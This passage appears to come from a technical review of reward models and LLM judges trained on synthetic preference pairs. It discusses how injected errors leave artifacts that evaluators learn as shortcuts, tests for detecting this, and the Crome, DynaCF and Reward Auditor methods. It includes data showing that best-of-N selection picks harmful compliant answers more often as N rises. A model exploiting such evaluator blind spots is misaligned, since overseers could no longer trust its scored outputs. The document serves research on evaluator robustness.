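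The researchers added this trait themselves, so the test shows that reward models are vulnerable to such cues, but not that altered instructions, contrasting prompts or injected errors leave cues as clear as a fixed opening phrase.

It would also help to know whether evaluators find manufactured rejected responses easier to identify than natural ones. Plan-RewardBench, which Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, has the data to test this. It contains 1,171 pairs of trajectories, which are records of a language model working on a task with tools. About 70% of the trajectories are ordinary attempts, 22% contain small changes made by a language model, and 8% contain errors inserted by fixed rules. But the published accuracies are grouped by type of task rather than type of rejected trajectory, so we can't make this comparison from them.

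The results for refusals of unsafe requests show that a cue can be present without evaluators using it well. In the 51 pairs of this type, the rejected trajectories average 2,233 tokens and the chosen ones 1,219, counting the material they share. An evaluator that preferred the shorter trajectory might therefore do quite well, but the six conventional reward models scored between 49% and 59%, close to guessing. Length may not have affected their scores, or they may have preferred longer trajectories, as many evaluators do. For the other types of task, the average lengths differ by about 5% or less.

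Plan-RewardBench also provides some evidence for manufactured pairs. The researchers had five evaluators choose the best of four attempts at tasks from a separate benchmark of tool use. The evaluators' ranking on these tasks almost matched their ranking on Plan-RewardBench. The best, Qwen-Plus, raised the score from 48.71 to 55.14, while a judge that was near chance on Plan-RewardBench reached only 49.41. Plan-RewardBench could evidently still distinguish strong evaluators from weak ones with manufactured trajectories included, though most of its trajectories were natural.

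*OS-Oracle* (2025) reports more surprising results in favour of synthetic errors. The researchers trained a critic to judge whether an action on a computer screen is correct, using 50,000 correct actions and either 50,000 synthetic wrong ones or 50,000 that GPT had labeled as wrong. The critic trained on synthetic errors did clearly better. The one trained on GPT's labels did worse than the baseline, which the researchers attribute to wrong labels.

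So a developer who can't reliably label natural errors may do better with artificial ones, despite the traces they leave. The RLCD experiments with a small generator also suggested this.

### What gains on human-labeled benchmarks show

Evaluators trained on manufactured pairs also get better at judging ordinary answers, which is the main evidence that they learn more than the traces of the method. Wang and colleagues' judge in *Self-Taught Evaluators* agreed with people slightly more often on MT-Bench and gained 5.5 points on HelpSteer2. OffsetBias brought a gain of about 4 points on MT-Bench's human votes. Nobody deliberately made the rejected responses in these benchmarks worse, so an evaluator that had learned only the traces of the method shouldn't have improved.

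This is good evidence that the evaluators learned something useful, but weaker evidence that they learned it from the faults in the rejected responses. Training a general chat model to compare answers can improve it regardless of what the pairs contain, as the safety gain from mathematics pairs suggested. A trace of the method can also happen to match what people like. For example, a reward model that learns from contrasting prompts to mark down curt replies will agree with people more often wherever they prefer longer ones.

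These gains also can't rule out a serious bias, because such a bias may barely lower the score on an ordinary benchmark. Suppose an evaluator is right on 75% of pairs, except that it always rejects an answer with a certain harmless trait if the other answer lacks it. If 5% of ordinary answers have the trait, and the trait is unrelated to quality, exactly one answer has it in 9.5% of pairs. The evaluator is right on only half of those pairs, so its overall accuracy falls from 75% to 72.6%.

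A loss of 2.4 points is easy to miss if the same training also improved judgment enough to add 5 points, because the benchmark would show a net gain of 2.6 points. But when the evaluator picks the best of 16 answers from an ordinary model, it will never pick an answer with the trait, however good, unless all 16 have it.

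## Tests for artifacts and ways to reduce them

An ordinary benchmark can make such a bias look small, and a test set made the same way as the training pairs can hide it completely. Suppose a developer makes 10,000 pairs by error injection, trains an evaluator on 9,000 and tests it on the rest. If the editing model added the word "always" to many rejected responses, it probably did so in both sets. An evaluator that marks down responses containing "always" will then do as well on the test pairs as on the training pairs, and adding more test pairs made the same way won't reveal the bias.

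*When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?* (Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk, 2026) studies this problem mathematically for a classifier that is trained on synthetic data and then used on real data, assuming the same rule gives the right label in both. If no kind of input is more than M times as common in the real data as in the synthetic data, the avoidable error on real data is at most M times the avoidable error on synthetic data. This guarantee fails when some real inputs never occur in the synthetic data. A flexible enough model can then be almost perfect on synthetic data and almost always wrong on those inputs. No amount of synthetic test data can rule this out, because it never contains those inputs.

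If the model and the true labels both change only gradually as the input changes, a limited guarantee holds again. The avoidable error is then at most the share of real inputs that lie too far from the synthetic ones.

To show that such bad classifiers exist, the researchers had four image generators recreate 10,400 real photographs of big cats and bears from captions, which gave 32,200 synthetic images. They trained a classifier on the synthetic images with correct labels and on the real photographs with reversed labels. It misclassified up to 0.5% of the synthetic images and 99.25% of the real ones.

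When Odunlami and colleagues trained 90 ordinary models on synthetic images alone, the models that made fewer errors on synthetic images also tended to make fewer on real ones (r² reached 0.92 for one generator). So a test set made the same way as the training data may help to rank evaluators, though it can't show that any of them works on natural answers. Preference pairs may be a harder case than these images, because a perturbation artifact can lead the evaluator to learn the wrong rule.

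### Five tests and what they can miss

A response-only test checks whether a classifier can pick the chosen response without seeing the instruction. The developer trains a small classifier on the two responses alone and tests it on pairs made from other instructions. An accuracy of 50% means that the classifier found no cues. A higher accuracy isn't necessarily bad, because good answers often look different from bad ones. *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models* (2024) found that the chosen responses were, on average, longer and harder to read in all four ordinary preference datasets it examined. The result therefore needs a baseline, such as the same classifier's accuracy on human-labelled pairs.

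This test can't detect a cue that depends on the instruction, such as how many of its words an answer repeats. It also shows only that a cue is available, not that an evaluator uses it. *Poolwise* (2026) has a useful companion test that keeps the answer and swaps the instruction. Two public reward models scored an answer higher under its own instruction than under any of three related ones about 94% to 97% of the time. Some of that preference came from the instructions alone. When one fixed reply replaced the real answers, the two models still scored the original instruction highest in 43% and 47% of cases, against 25% by chance. These models clearly use the instruction, but they could pass this test by matching the answer's topic to the instruction's.

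A developer can also train an evaluator on some kinds of error, such as wrong facts and omissions, and test it on another, such as changed numbers. If its accuracy drops sharply, it has probably learned to spot particular edits. High accuracy is harder to interpret, because the same model usually writes every kind of error and may leave the same traces in all of them.

Testing on natural errors from the same generator avoids that problem. *World Models in Words* (2026) compares the two tests for a model that reasons about physical changes in images. After training on artificial errors, the model preferred the valid answer in 79% of pairs with a kind of error left out of training, but in only 71% of pairs with natural errors.

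A gap like this may only mean that natural errors are harder to spot, so the developer should also test the evaluator as it was before training. Making the artificial errors look like natural ones doesn't guarantee that the evaluator will pass, as Wu and colleagues found with self-correction. The test also needs an answer key or human labels. Both answers in a pair should come from the same model, because *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models slightly favour answers from the model they were built on.

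The result can also go out of date. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews 58 studies of systems that check answers during reinforcement learning. It finds that a checker's errors shift as the answering model improves and recommends measuring the checker on that model's own outputs.

The harmless-rewrite test changes the wording of the chosen response but not its meaning. The developer then checks how much the score changes and whether the rejected response now scores higher. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) makes such rewrites by prompting GPT-4o-mini to keep the facts and vary the style. The model that wrote the errors is the best one to make the rewrite when the developer is looking for traces of error injection. If the evaluator has learned to penalize that model's wording, the rewritten response should score lower.

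Someone has to read a sample of the rewrites, because a rewrite can introduce a mistake or make an answer clearer. The test also cannot detect traces that appear only when the editor tries to write badly, such as an exaggerated fault.

Best-of-N selection tests the evaluator in use. The evaluator picks the best of N ordinary answers, with N rising from 1 to perhaps 64, and people or an independent judge grade its picks. The grades should rise and then level off. If they fall while the evaluator's own scores keep rising, the larger N is giving the evaluator more chances to pick answers it overrates.

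This test is much better at finding undeserved bonuses than undeserved penalties. Suppose 2% of ordinary answers have some harmless trait. If the evaluator gives the trait a very large bonus, it picks an answer with the trait 28% of the time at N = 16 and 73% of the time at N = 64. If it gives the trait a very large penalty, it almost never picks an answer with the trait, but excluding 2% of the candidates hardly changes the grades. Traces in rejected responses produce penalties, which best-of-N selection can easily miss.

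### How to read a set of results

The numbers in this table are invented. Evaluators A and B started from the same model and trained on pairs made by error injection, but with different recipes. The editor that wrote each evaluator's training errors also made the harmless rewrites used to test that evaluator.

| Test | Before training | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| New pairs from the evaluator's own recipe | 68% | 95% | 90% |
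| A kind of error left out of training | 66% | 91% | 80% |
| Natural errors by the same generator | 64% | 59% | 73% |
| Rankings reversed by a harmless rewrite | 8% | 30% | 7% |
| Average grade of the pick, N = 1 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Average grade of the pick, N = 16 | 66 | 64 | 70 |
| Average grade of the pick, N = 64 | 67 | 58 | 72 |

Suppose also that a response-only classifier is right on 86% of A's training pairs and 64% of B's, compared with 62% of human-labelled pairs.

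A is worse at spotting natural errors than it was before training, although a developer who saw only the first two rows would choose it. The rewrites suggest why, since A often ranks a good answer below a bad one after A's editor has rewritten the good one. The response-only result also shows that A's training pairs contained strong cues. The answers A picks get worse as N increases from 16 to 64.

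B's accuracy is 17 points lower on natural errors than on pairs from its own recipe. This gap isn't good evidence of an artifact, because B still gained 9 points on natural errors, and harmless rewrites hardly affect B. Perhaps the injected errors were easier to find.

If A had failed on natural errors but passed the rewrite test, the more likely explanation would be that its training errors were too easy or too narrow. Training on more varied errors might then help, but removing the editor's traces would not.

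Results can also vary between training runs. When Odunlami and colleagues gradually moved simple synthetic data away from the real data, they reached a point where some runs were still as accurate as possible and others did no better than chance. A developer who tests only one run of each recipe may therefore mistake random variation for a difference between the recipes.

### Reward Auditor

A harmless change can reduce an evaluator's confidence without reversing its ranking. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, measure this with a statistical test. For each pair, they compute the reward model's confidence in the right label, σ(score gap), before and after a change. If d is the drop in confidence, the effect size is

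average of d / standard deviation of d.

A sign-flip test checks whether the drop could be due to chance. It randomly flips the signs of the individual drops and recomputes the test statistic, B times in total. If c of the recomputed values are at least as large as the original, the p-value is (c + 1) / (B + 1). The procedure also corrects for testing many changes at once. A reward model fails if the drop is statistically significant and the effect size exceeds a limit that the user sets.

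Five of the ten changes alter the instruction, for example by adding typing errors or an irrelevant web link. The other five alter the answers by substituting synonyms, lengthening the text, adding Markdown formatting, translating it, or translating it and adding structure. Zang and colleagues tested 26 reward models on the chat pairs of RM-Bench and report that 21 failed. Changing the answers did more damage than changing the instruction, and synonyms and translation did the most.

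Some of these drops are reasonable. Replacing words with synonyms can change what an answer means, and a model trained mostly on English may have good reason to be less sure about a translation. The effect size can also be misleading. An average drop in confidence of 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.01 gives an effect size of 1, while a drop ten times as large, 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.40 gives only 0.25.

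The 26 models include the reward model from OffsetBias and the one its developers started from, so the results give a rough comparison of a model before and after training on manufactured pairs. Positive numbers mean confidence fell.

| Change | Original model | OffsetBias model |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors in the instruction | 0.202 | 0.385 |
| Irrelevant web link | 0.466 | 0.530 |
| Longer answers | −0.069 | −0.202 |
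| Markdown formatting | 0.013 | −0.112 |
| Synonyms | 0.328 | 0.376 |
| Translation | 0.550 | 0.741 |

The OffsetBias model and the original are both robust when answers become longer or more heavily formatted. The OffsetBias model is more sensitive than the original to the other four changes, and its score for translation is the worst of all 26 models. The manufactured pairs may not be the cause, since the developers also merged two models. But correcting a preference for long, polished answers didn't make the model more stable in general.

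Zang and colleagues also tested whether sensitivity matters in training. With each of five low-sensitivity and five high-sensitivity reward models, they trained one assistant on clean data and another on data with the same kinds of changes. The assistant trained on changed data tended to do worse against its clean-data counterpart when the reward model was more sensitive, with a rank correlation of −0.881. Choosing reward models from the two extremes tends to make such a correlation stronger. The experiment also provides little evidence about artifacts from manufactured pairs, because none of the ten changes imitates them. To test for those artifacts, a developer would have to add a rewrite by the model that made the rejected responses.

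### Crome

Crome, which Srivastava and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in June 2025, adds two kinds of artificial pairs to a reward model's training data. One kind teaches the model what should affect the score, and the other what shouldn't.

1. The researchers start with about 60,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. For each question, Gemini 2.0 Flash identifies five attributes that determine quality, such as accuracy or completeness.
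2. Gemini rewrites answers to change one attribute at a time. It improves rejected answers and worsens chosen ones, and is told to leave everything else alone. An improved answer beats its original, and an original beats its worsened version.
3. The researchers make neutral pairs by attaching two answers to an unrelated question. Both answers are now useless, so the label is a tie.
4. A reward model trained only on the original pairs filters the new ones. A pair with a better and a worse answer stays if this model gives the right label a probability below 80%. A neutral pair stays if the model gives either answer a probability above 70%.
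5. The final reward model trains on the original pairs and the remaining new ones, about 3.5 times as many as the original dataset.

For the preference pairs, the loss is the usual one. For a neutral pair with a score gap of Δ, it is

−½ · [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)].

This is smallest, at 0.693, when the two scores are equal. A gap of 2 in either direction raises it to 1.127. The two losses count equally. (The paper's printed formula subtracts the second loss, which would reward large gaps and is presumably a slip.)

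In an example about the causes of global warming, the five attributes include format and conciseness, though elsewhere the paper treats formatting and length as irrelevant. Format matters in this example because the user asked for a table. Having Gemini choose the attributes for each question allows for such cases, but any bias in Gemini's quality judgments also goes into the labels.

A filter like this tends to raise the share of wrong labels. Srivastava and colleagues also describe checks on the attributes and the finished pairs, but they don't report having people check how many labels are right.

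### Crome's results

The researchers compared Crome with ordinary training and with RRM, the earlier method for ignoring artifacts. RRM also uses answers from other questions, but it doesn't edit individual attributes. The table shows results for reward models built on Gemma-2-9B. One version reads both answers together, and the other scores each answer separately.

| Version | Training | Held-out UltraFeedback pairs | RewardBench | reWordBench |
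|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads both answers | Ordinary | 74.55 | 81.22 | 59.97 |
| Reads both answers | RRM | 75.20 | 82.54 | 64.68 |
| Reads both answers | Crome | 74.02 | 87.84 | 72.71 |
| Scores each answer | Ordinary | 74.60 | 79.14 | 61.48 |
| Scores each answer | RRM | 74.75 | 83.46 | 65.69 |
| Scores each answer | Crome | 74.00 | 85.46 | 69.81 |

reWordBench applies changes that should not affect the ranking, such as paraphrases or renamed variables in code, to the pairs in RewardBench. Its makers had not released it, so Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt it from the description.

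The first column of results shows how testing on a held-out set can miss an improvement. Crome was slightly worse than ordinary training on new pairs from the original dataset but 8 to 13 points better on reWordBench, so a developer who relied on held-out pairs would have rejected it.

The largest gain over RRM that the paper reports on RewardBench is 5.4 points, most of it from Safety and Reasoning. RRM scored higher on Chat Hard in three of the six comparisons, probably because it trains on pairs in which the rejected answer was written for a different question, and half of Chat Hard consists of such pairs.

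Harmless changes still lower Crome's accuracy considerably. By the researchers' measure, its accuracy was 19.8% lower on reWordBench than on RewardBench, compared with 21.5% lower for RRM.

Crome's best-of-N advantage over the ordinary reward model was about the same at N = 4 and N = 32, although its win rate rose. When GPT-4 compared the answers the two models picked, Crome won 28% and lost 14% at N = 4, and won 45% and lost 22% at N = 32. Excluding ties, it won 67% of the comparisons both times. Its wins and losses both rose because the two models picked the same answer less often when they had more to choose from.

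The safety results show why it's worth checking absolute quality too. The researchers measured how often the picked answer complied with a harmful request.

| N | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32.76% | 32.47% | 32.18% |
| 8 | 38.49% | 38.24% | 36.42% |
| 32 | 42.11% | 41.70% | 39.39% |

All three reward models, including Crome, pick harmful answers more often as N rises, which is the warning sign a best-of-N test is meant to reveal. Crome picks them less often than the other two at every N, and the paper presents this as a growing advantage.

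### Whether neutral pairs cancel the editor's traces

In Crome, Gemini writes the edits but not the original answers, which could give the reward model a cue about which model wrote an answer. The design partly prevents this, because Gemini's rewrites are preferred when they improve an answer and rejected when they worsen one. But the filter may upset that balance, and the paper doesn't report how many rewrites of each kind remain after filtering. Gemini may also leave different traces when it improves an answer than when it worsens one.

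The neutral pairs should help with those traces. If an original answer and its worsened version tie under an unrelated question, a reward model that always marks down the traces of worsening pays for it. But it has a way out. Let t(y) be a score for the traces in answer y, and let g(x, y) be 1 if the answer is relevant to question x and 0 if it isn't. The reward

r(x, y) = g(x, y) · t(y)

uses the traces fully under the original question and gives a tie under an unrelated one. It fits both kinds of pair without measuring quality. Srivastava and colleagues describe nearly this outcome themselves. In their example, a model that wrongly rewards bullet points learns to reward them only when the answer is relevant.

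This rule may be harder for a real model to learn than ignoring the traces, so neutral pairs probably do reduce the traces' influence. The ablations partly support this. Every kind of neutral pair the researchers tried improved average results on RewardBench and reWordBench over a version trained without them. Ties under unrelated questions gave the best RewardBench score.

The best reWordBench score came from ties under the original question. For these, Gemini rewrites the rejected answer to match the chosen one's content while keeping the rejected answer's style. The model can't use the relevance rule to get around such a tie. The researchers also describe having the editor repair an answer it had made worse, then treating the repaired version and the original as a tie. This is the most direct remedy because the two should differ mainly in the editor's traces. But if the repair is incomplete,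 the tie teaches the model to ignore a real fault. They report that the rewrites often don't match the content exactly.

When the open model Gemma-3-27B replaced Gemini as the editor, Crome's lead over RRM fell from 5.3 to 2.6 points on RewardBench and from 8.0 to 3.2 on reWordBench. The researchers take the remaining lead as a sign that the method itself works, but half or more of the original lead seems to depend on which model writes the edits.

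The paper also proves that, in a simplified model, edited pairs reveal which attributes matter, and the number of irrelevant features hardly affects the error. The proof assumes that changing a real attribute never changes an irrelevant one, and therefore that the editor leaves no traces. The paper acknowledges that this isn't true in practice.

### DynaCF

A developer can give less weight to pairs that a surface cue may explain, rather than adding new pairs. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) does this by repeating the harmless-rewrite test throughout training.

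Before training, fixed rules produce several harmless versions of each chosen response. The rules remove headings and bullet points, cut repetition, or replace flattering phrases. They also shorten the response if it is much longer than the rejected one. In mathematics and code, each version must keep every number and most of the original words.

During training, the current reward model scores these versions. For each pair, the method computes

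s = average change in the score gap + μ · share of rewrites that reverse the ranking,

where μ sets how much a reversal counts. The pair's usual loss is then multiplied by a weight of max(0.1, 1 − s). Suppose the gap is 1.2 and two rewrites change it to 1.0 and 0.8. The average change is 0.3 with no reversals, so the weight is 0.7. If the average change were 0.9 or more, the weight would be 0.1.

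Liu and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen3 on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences. In RM-Bench's hard pairs, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

| Model | Training | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, hard pairs | RewardBench | *RewardBench 2* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Ordinary | 69.0 | 41.3 | 83.2 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | DynaCF | 73.1 | 50.0 | 85.5 | 66.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Ordinary | 72.2 | 49.8 | 86.9 | 67.9 |
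| Qwen3-8B | DynaCF | 74.2 | 54.4 | 87.5 | 68.0 |

Accuracy improved most on the hard pairs, as expected if the model had been relying on style. But the smaller model still reached only 50% on them, which is no better than guessing. The larger model gained less and hardly improved on the last benchmark.

The results depend heavily on when the weights are calculated. Calculating them only once, before training, gave the smaller model an RM-Bench score of 66.4, below the 69.0 from ordinary training. An untrained reward model doesn't yet depend on the cues it will later learn, so its outputs are a poor basis for setting the weights. Updating the weights more often steadily improved the score. The method uses about 12% more computing time.

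Training on the rewrites as extra preference pairs worked slightly worse than using them only to set weights. The average over the three benchmarks was 74.9 with weights alone and 74.4 or 73.8 with the extra pairs, depending on how much those pairs counted. These differences are small, and the paper reports no repeated runs.

DynaCF rewrites only the chosen response, while most perturbation artifacts in manufactured pairs are in the rejected one. The researchers list this as a limitation, and a version that rewrites both seems possible. The rules cover only cues that someone thought of in advance. They would also lower the weight of a pair in which bullet points raise the score, even if the user had asked for a list.

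### Simpler remedies

Three simpler remedies are passing both answers through the same editor, varying the perturbations, and mixing in ordinary pairs. The table shows each one applied to the harmless trait from the earlier example, which occurs in 40% of rejected answers and 5% of chosen ones. The penalty is the best fit to the pairs if the evaluator looks only at this trait.

| Remedy | Trait in chosen responses | Trait in rejected responses | Penalty in points |
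|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 40% | 2.54 |
| The same editor rewrites both answers | 30% | 40% | 0.44 |
| Eight editing prompts, each with its own trait | 5% | 9.4% | 0.68 per trait |
| Half of the pairs are ordinary | 5% | 22.5% | 1.71 |
| Nine-tenths of the pairs are ordinary | 5% | 8.5% | 0.57 |

The second row assumes that the editor produces the trait in 30% of its harmless rewrites. The last two assume that 5% of all ordinary answers have it.

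The developer can edit both responses, making a change meant to be harmless to the chosen one and a harmful change to the rejected one. Signs of editing are then a poor guide to the label. Adding an error can still leave traces that a harmless change doesn't, such as a word that the generator would rarely use there. The change meant to be harmless can also damage the chosen response, so the developer has to check both.

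The evidence for this remedy is encouraging but indirect. Adding harmless edits to CLIP's training partly corrected its tendency to treat every change as a mistake. Crome's tied pairs under the original question are similar, and they gave its best result on harmless changes. Neither experiment tested preference pairs in which one generator wrote and edited everything.

Varying the perturbations weakens each trace, but an evaluator can learn several traces at once. In the eight-prompt example, if the traits occur independently, an evaluator that counts all eight is still right about 63% of the time, compared with 67.5% when there was only one trait. Variety therefore makes the penalty for any one harmless trait much smaller but leaves most of the shortcut in place. It may work better with several editing models, because different prompts to a single model can leave the same traces.

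The 8-point gap in *World Models in Words* remained after training on several families of errors, and the paper recommends using more diverse ones. But Wu and colleagues' results suggest that even very broad coverage of natural errors may not be enough.

Mixing in ordinary pairs reduces the penalty for the trait slowly. When half of the pairs are ordinary, the penalty is still about two-thirds of its original size. Ordinary pairs with the opposite cue, as in OffsetBias, should reduce it faster, but the search experiments suggest that mixing can fail.

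In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, adding human-labelled pairs brought no consistent gain, but the experiment measured overall benchmark scores, so it could have missed a change in how much the judge relied on artifacts.

If human-labelled pairs are scarce, some of them may be best used for testing. Odunlami and colleagues recommend real data for validation and for choosing between models, even when most of the training data is synthetic. A sample of 500 natural pairs is enough to measure an accuracy near 70% to within about 4 points. That margin is too wide to distinguish two similar evaluators, but narrow enough to easily identify one that scores 95% on pairs made the same way as its training data and 59% on natural errors.
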